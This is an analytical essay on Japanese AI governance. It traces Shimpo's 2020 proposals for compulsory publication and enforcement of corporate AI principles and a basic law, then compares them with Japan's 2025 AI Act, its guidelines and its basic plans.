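About ten Japanese companies had published AI principles when Shimpo wrote the article in January 2020. He predicted that many more would do so that year, adopting versions of the Conference's principles for developers and users. He expected some to publish principles only because others had, and thought they might simply copy the text.

Shimpo listed 97 sets of principles in the slides for the talk. Of these, 32 came from the public sector, 41 from private bodies such as universities and campaign groups, and 24 from companies, though the company count includes an Italian government agency. Five of the companies were Japanese: Sony, NEC, Fujitsu, NTT Docomo and NTT Data. Shimpo recorded who published each set but didn't test whether anyone followed it. He expected other researchers to draw up tables showing which principles appeared in which documents. He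 thought such work indispensable while the field was young, but insisted that publishing a principle has no value in itself.

Shimpo worried about the precedent set by company privacy policies. Japan's privacy statute requires businesses to publish certain facts about the personal data they hold, but not a general privacy policy. Many publish one anyway, because the cabinet encouraged it in 2004. Some businesses copied another company's policy so carelessly that they left the other company's name in. By 2020 Shimpo no longer saw that, but many policies were still identical. In 2011 an expert committee of Japan's Consumer Commission had concluded that privacy policies had become largely empty.

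Shimpo's explanation was that a company faced no consequences for ignoring its own policy. As long as it made the compulsory disclosures properly, it could post a policy and then do something else without breaking the law. The same was true of AI principles. He gave no example of a company that had copied its AI principles, so he was predicting by analogy, but the incentives were much the same.

### Penalties for broken promises

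Shimpo suggested legally requiring businesses to publish their AI principles. The authorities could then act against a business whose conduct didn't match what it had published.

Shimpo's model for enforcement was section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company promises safeguards in its privacy policy and doesn't provide them, the Federal Trade Commission can treat the promise as deceptive. It can order the company to stop after a hearing, and can also seek an injunction. A company that disobeys the order faces a civil penalty, which Shimpo put at up to $10,000 a day for each violation. Some businesses, including banks, airlines and telecommunications carriers, answer to other regulators instead.

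Suppose a company that makes care robots announces that recordings never leave the home, but its robots upload them. A Japanese regulator in 2020 would have had to show that the company had broken some other law. Under Shimpo's proposal, the false statement would be enough. It would be much harder to act against a company that had copied MIC's wording and promised only to take privacy into consideration. The remedy therefore works best on specific promises and could push cautious companies towards vague ones. A disclosure law could prevent this by setting how specific the principles must be, but Shimpo didn't go into that.

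Section 5 punishes businesses that make false promises but not those that make none, so the proposal also needs compulsory publication. Japan already required financial firms to publish their policies on conflicts of interest and on soliciting customers. In May 2019 Shimpo told Japan's privacy regulator that it should move towards enforcement against businesses that broke their own privacy policies. The regulator's plan for revising the privacy statute, issued that December, added to the compulsory disclosures but did not include such enforcement.

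### A basic law and the OECD precedent

A basic law in Japan sets the aims of policy in a field and leaves most of the detail to other laws. Shimpo proposed one to promote emerging technologies, and called it his second tentative proposal after the New Eight Principles. It would put principles that had been non-binding into a statute. He hoped to avoid the fears of regulation that his 2015 proposal had raised by presenting the law as a way to promote technology. He also expected companies to benefit, since they could show customers that they used AI safely.

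The slides contain a one-page outline of this law, which Shimpo noted he had copied from Japan's 2000 basic law on information networks. Its aims include spreading the benefits of new technology to everyone and making industry more competitive. Its policies include research, education, government use of technology, safety and international cooperation. The outline lists no AI principles or penalties, and Shimpo left open how the proposed law would fit with the disclosure duty.

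He expected principles to gain force in this way mainly because the OECD privacy principles had spread into national statutes. He inferred that non-binding principles can become universal if legislators in different countries keep referring to them.

The precedent is weaker than it looks, partly for reasons Shimpo himself gave. He thought the eight principles had proved universal because they survived the 2013 revision, but he also recalled that the members had disagreed about how to revise them. The EU wanted to base privacy protection on fundamental rights, while others objected to absolute protection at a time when cloud services and social networks were moving personal data around the world. A deadlock would have left the principles unchanged whether or not they were universal. The EU's privacy legislation, to which other countries had to respond, may also explain much of the spread of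 privacy law. If so, binding rules in one large market mattered at least as much as the OECD's non-binding ones.

The OECD's recommendation on AI of 22 May 2019 was the obvious candidate to repeat this history. Its five principles cover inclusive growth and well-being, human-centred values and fairness, transparency, robustness and safety, and accountability. It also includes five recommendations for governments, such as investing in research and preparing workers for changes in employment. All 36 OECD members and several other countries, including Argentina and Brazil, adopted it. Like the privacy guidelines, it isn't binding. Shimpo expected it to carry more weight than principles from individual organisations because of the OECD's influence on governments.

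### Credit for the Conference

Shimpo wrote that the Conference had started earlier and worked in more detail than other countries had. He said this work led to the announcement at Takamatsu in 2016 and then to the OECD's recommendation, and gave Japan the initiative. The dates don't quite fit, since the Takamatsu principles came from MIC's earlier study group.

Shimpo presented the New Eight Principles as a step towards his own basic law, and a diagram in the slides leads directly from the principles to the law. He did not claim that MIC's principles came from the New Eight Principles, but he might have been too polite to claim this in the ministry's journal.

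But Shimpo did claim some credit for the OECD's recommendation. In the slides, he traced the idea to a conference call of the OECD's working party on security and privacy on 9 September 2016, where he said that AI and robots needed basic principles. As a result, he recalled, the working party added a phrase about "due attention to emergence of new technologies" to a draft of its mandate. That phrase doesn't mention principles, and MIC's minister had already suggested in April that the OECD help with them.

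### MIC's case for soft law

MIC wanted principles that other countries could share and that wouldn't overburden developers. According to the basic philosophy of the 2017 draft guidelines, binding rules were also undesirable because AI was changing quickly and a rule written for one technique might hold back another. Guidance is also easier to revise than a statute.

In the talk, Shimpo complained that the EU was making concrete proposals for rules while Japan only listed non-binding items. He asked why the principles had not reached researchers even though Japan had started so early. He also thought that having several competing sets of principles made each less valuable, and he wanted a single set.

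The 2019 ethics guidelines from the EU's expert group included a list of questions that organisations could use to assess their own systems. By January 2020 the European Commission was preparing a policy paper on regulation, which Shimpo knew from a leaked draft. The options ranged from voluntary measures to binding rules for high-risk uses, and the possible duties included risk assessments and checks on the quality of training data. Shimpo feared that, as had happened with privacy law, the EU would set rules that Japan would have to follow, despite Japan's early lead.

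MIC's arguments are strong against detailed technical rules but weaker against the disclosure proposal, which would still let a company choose its own methods and rewrite its principles when the technology changed. The main burden would fall on companies that did not follow their own stated principles. Still, a small developer might need a lawyer to check every promise, and some might avoid AI altogether. Shimpo himself had warned of such a chilling effect in Japanese research.

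Shimpo also did not think binding rules would work everywhere. Nearly half of the slides are about lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention. He considered a ban practically impossible because anyone could combine a weapon with a drone that costs a few hundred dollars. His disclosure proposal deals with an easier case, a business that has customers and makes public statements.

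### From the merged guidelines to the AI Act

In April 2024 MIC and the industry ministry merged their overlapping guidelines into the AI Guidelines for Business, which are also soft law. Version 1.1 came out on 28 March 2025, according to the law firm White & Case (2026), in *日本初の「AI 法」が成立*. Version 1.2 followed on 31 March 2026, according to another firm, One Asia Lawyers Group (2026), in *日本の AI 法制*. But the government also kept the separate Social Principles of Human-Centric AI from 2019, so Japan still didn't have the single set that Shimpo wanted.

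The government sent an AI bill to parliament on 28 February 2025. According to Nishimura & Asahi (2025), in *AI新法を読み解く*, its two main reasons were that Japan was falling behind in developing and using AI and that the public was increasingly anxious about AI. Parliament passed the bill on 28 May. The official summary, Japanese Law Translation's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization*, states the aim of making Japan the "friendliest country to develop and utilize AI".

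The Act places few duties on companies and sets no penalties. In the official English version, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related* (2025), businesses should try to make active use of AI and must cooperate with government measures. The government has more duties, including issuing guidelines in line with international norms, studying cases in which the misuse of AI has infringed people's rights, and giving guidance and advice. The prime minister chairs a headquarters that includes every cabinet minister and drafts a national AI plan.

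The headquarters adopted its guidelines on 19 December 2025. The cabinet approved the first AI Basic Plan four days later and a second on 14 July 2026.

### How close the Act is to Shimpo's proposals

| | Shimpo's proposals (2019–2020) | AI Act (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Emerging technologies in general | AI |
| Main aim | Promoting their use | Promoting AI research, development and use |
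| Principles in the statute | Existing non-binding principles | Mostly goals for national policy |
| Must companies publish AI principles? | Yes | No |
| If a company breaks its published word | Possible legal action | No penalty under the Act |
| If AI infringes people's rights | Not specified | The government studies the case and gives guidance or advice |

Shimpo's outline and the Act cover many of the same policies, including research, education, government use of the technology and international cooperation. This overlap is weak evidence that the outline influenced the Act. Shimpo had copied his outline from the basic law of 2000, and the Act refers to the basic law on digital society that replaced it in 2021. Officials could have found the same policies in those laws without reading Shimpo.

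The Act's principles are quite different from those in MIC's guidelines. Most concern national policy, such as keeping the ability to develop AI in Japan, strengthening the industry and taking a leading role abroad. One paragraph deals with misuse and calls for transparency, because AI could otherwise contribute to crime, leaks of personal data and copyright infringement. The Act doesn't mention fairness or accountability.

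There is little evidence about whether Shimpo had any part in the Act. The minutes of the government's expert panel on AI strategy for 19 September 2025 and 9 April 2026 don't list him as attending, but both meetings took place after the Act had passed, so they don't show who advised the government earlier.

One Asia Lawyers Group describes the result as a basic law plus soft law. Shimpo had wanted the basic law, but the Act does not address the problem of empty principles he described in 2020. The government still relies on guidelines to encourage voluntary efforts by businesses, as it explained in *人工知能基本計画（案）* (2026), the draft of the second AI Basic Plan. It also promised to keep reviewing the AI Act, so penalties could come later.

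The draft plan also mentions a privacy bill that comes closer to Shimpo's idea of sanctions. The bill would let businesses share personal data without consent for AI development that counts as statistical work, and would introduce surcharges for those that broke the conditions. However, a business would be charged for breaking the statute, not for ignoring its own published policy.
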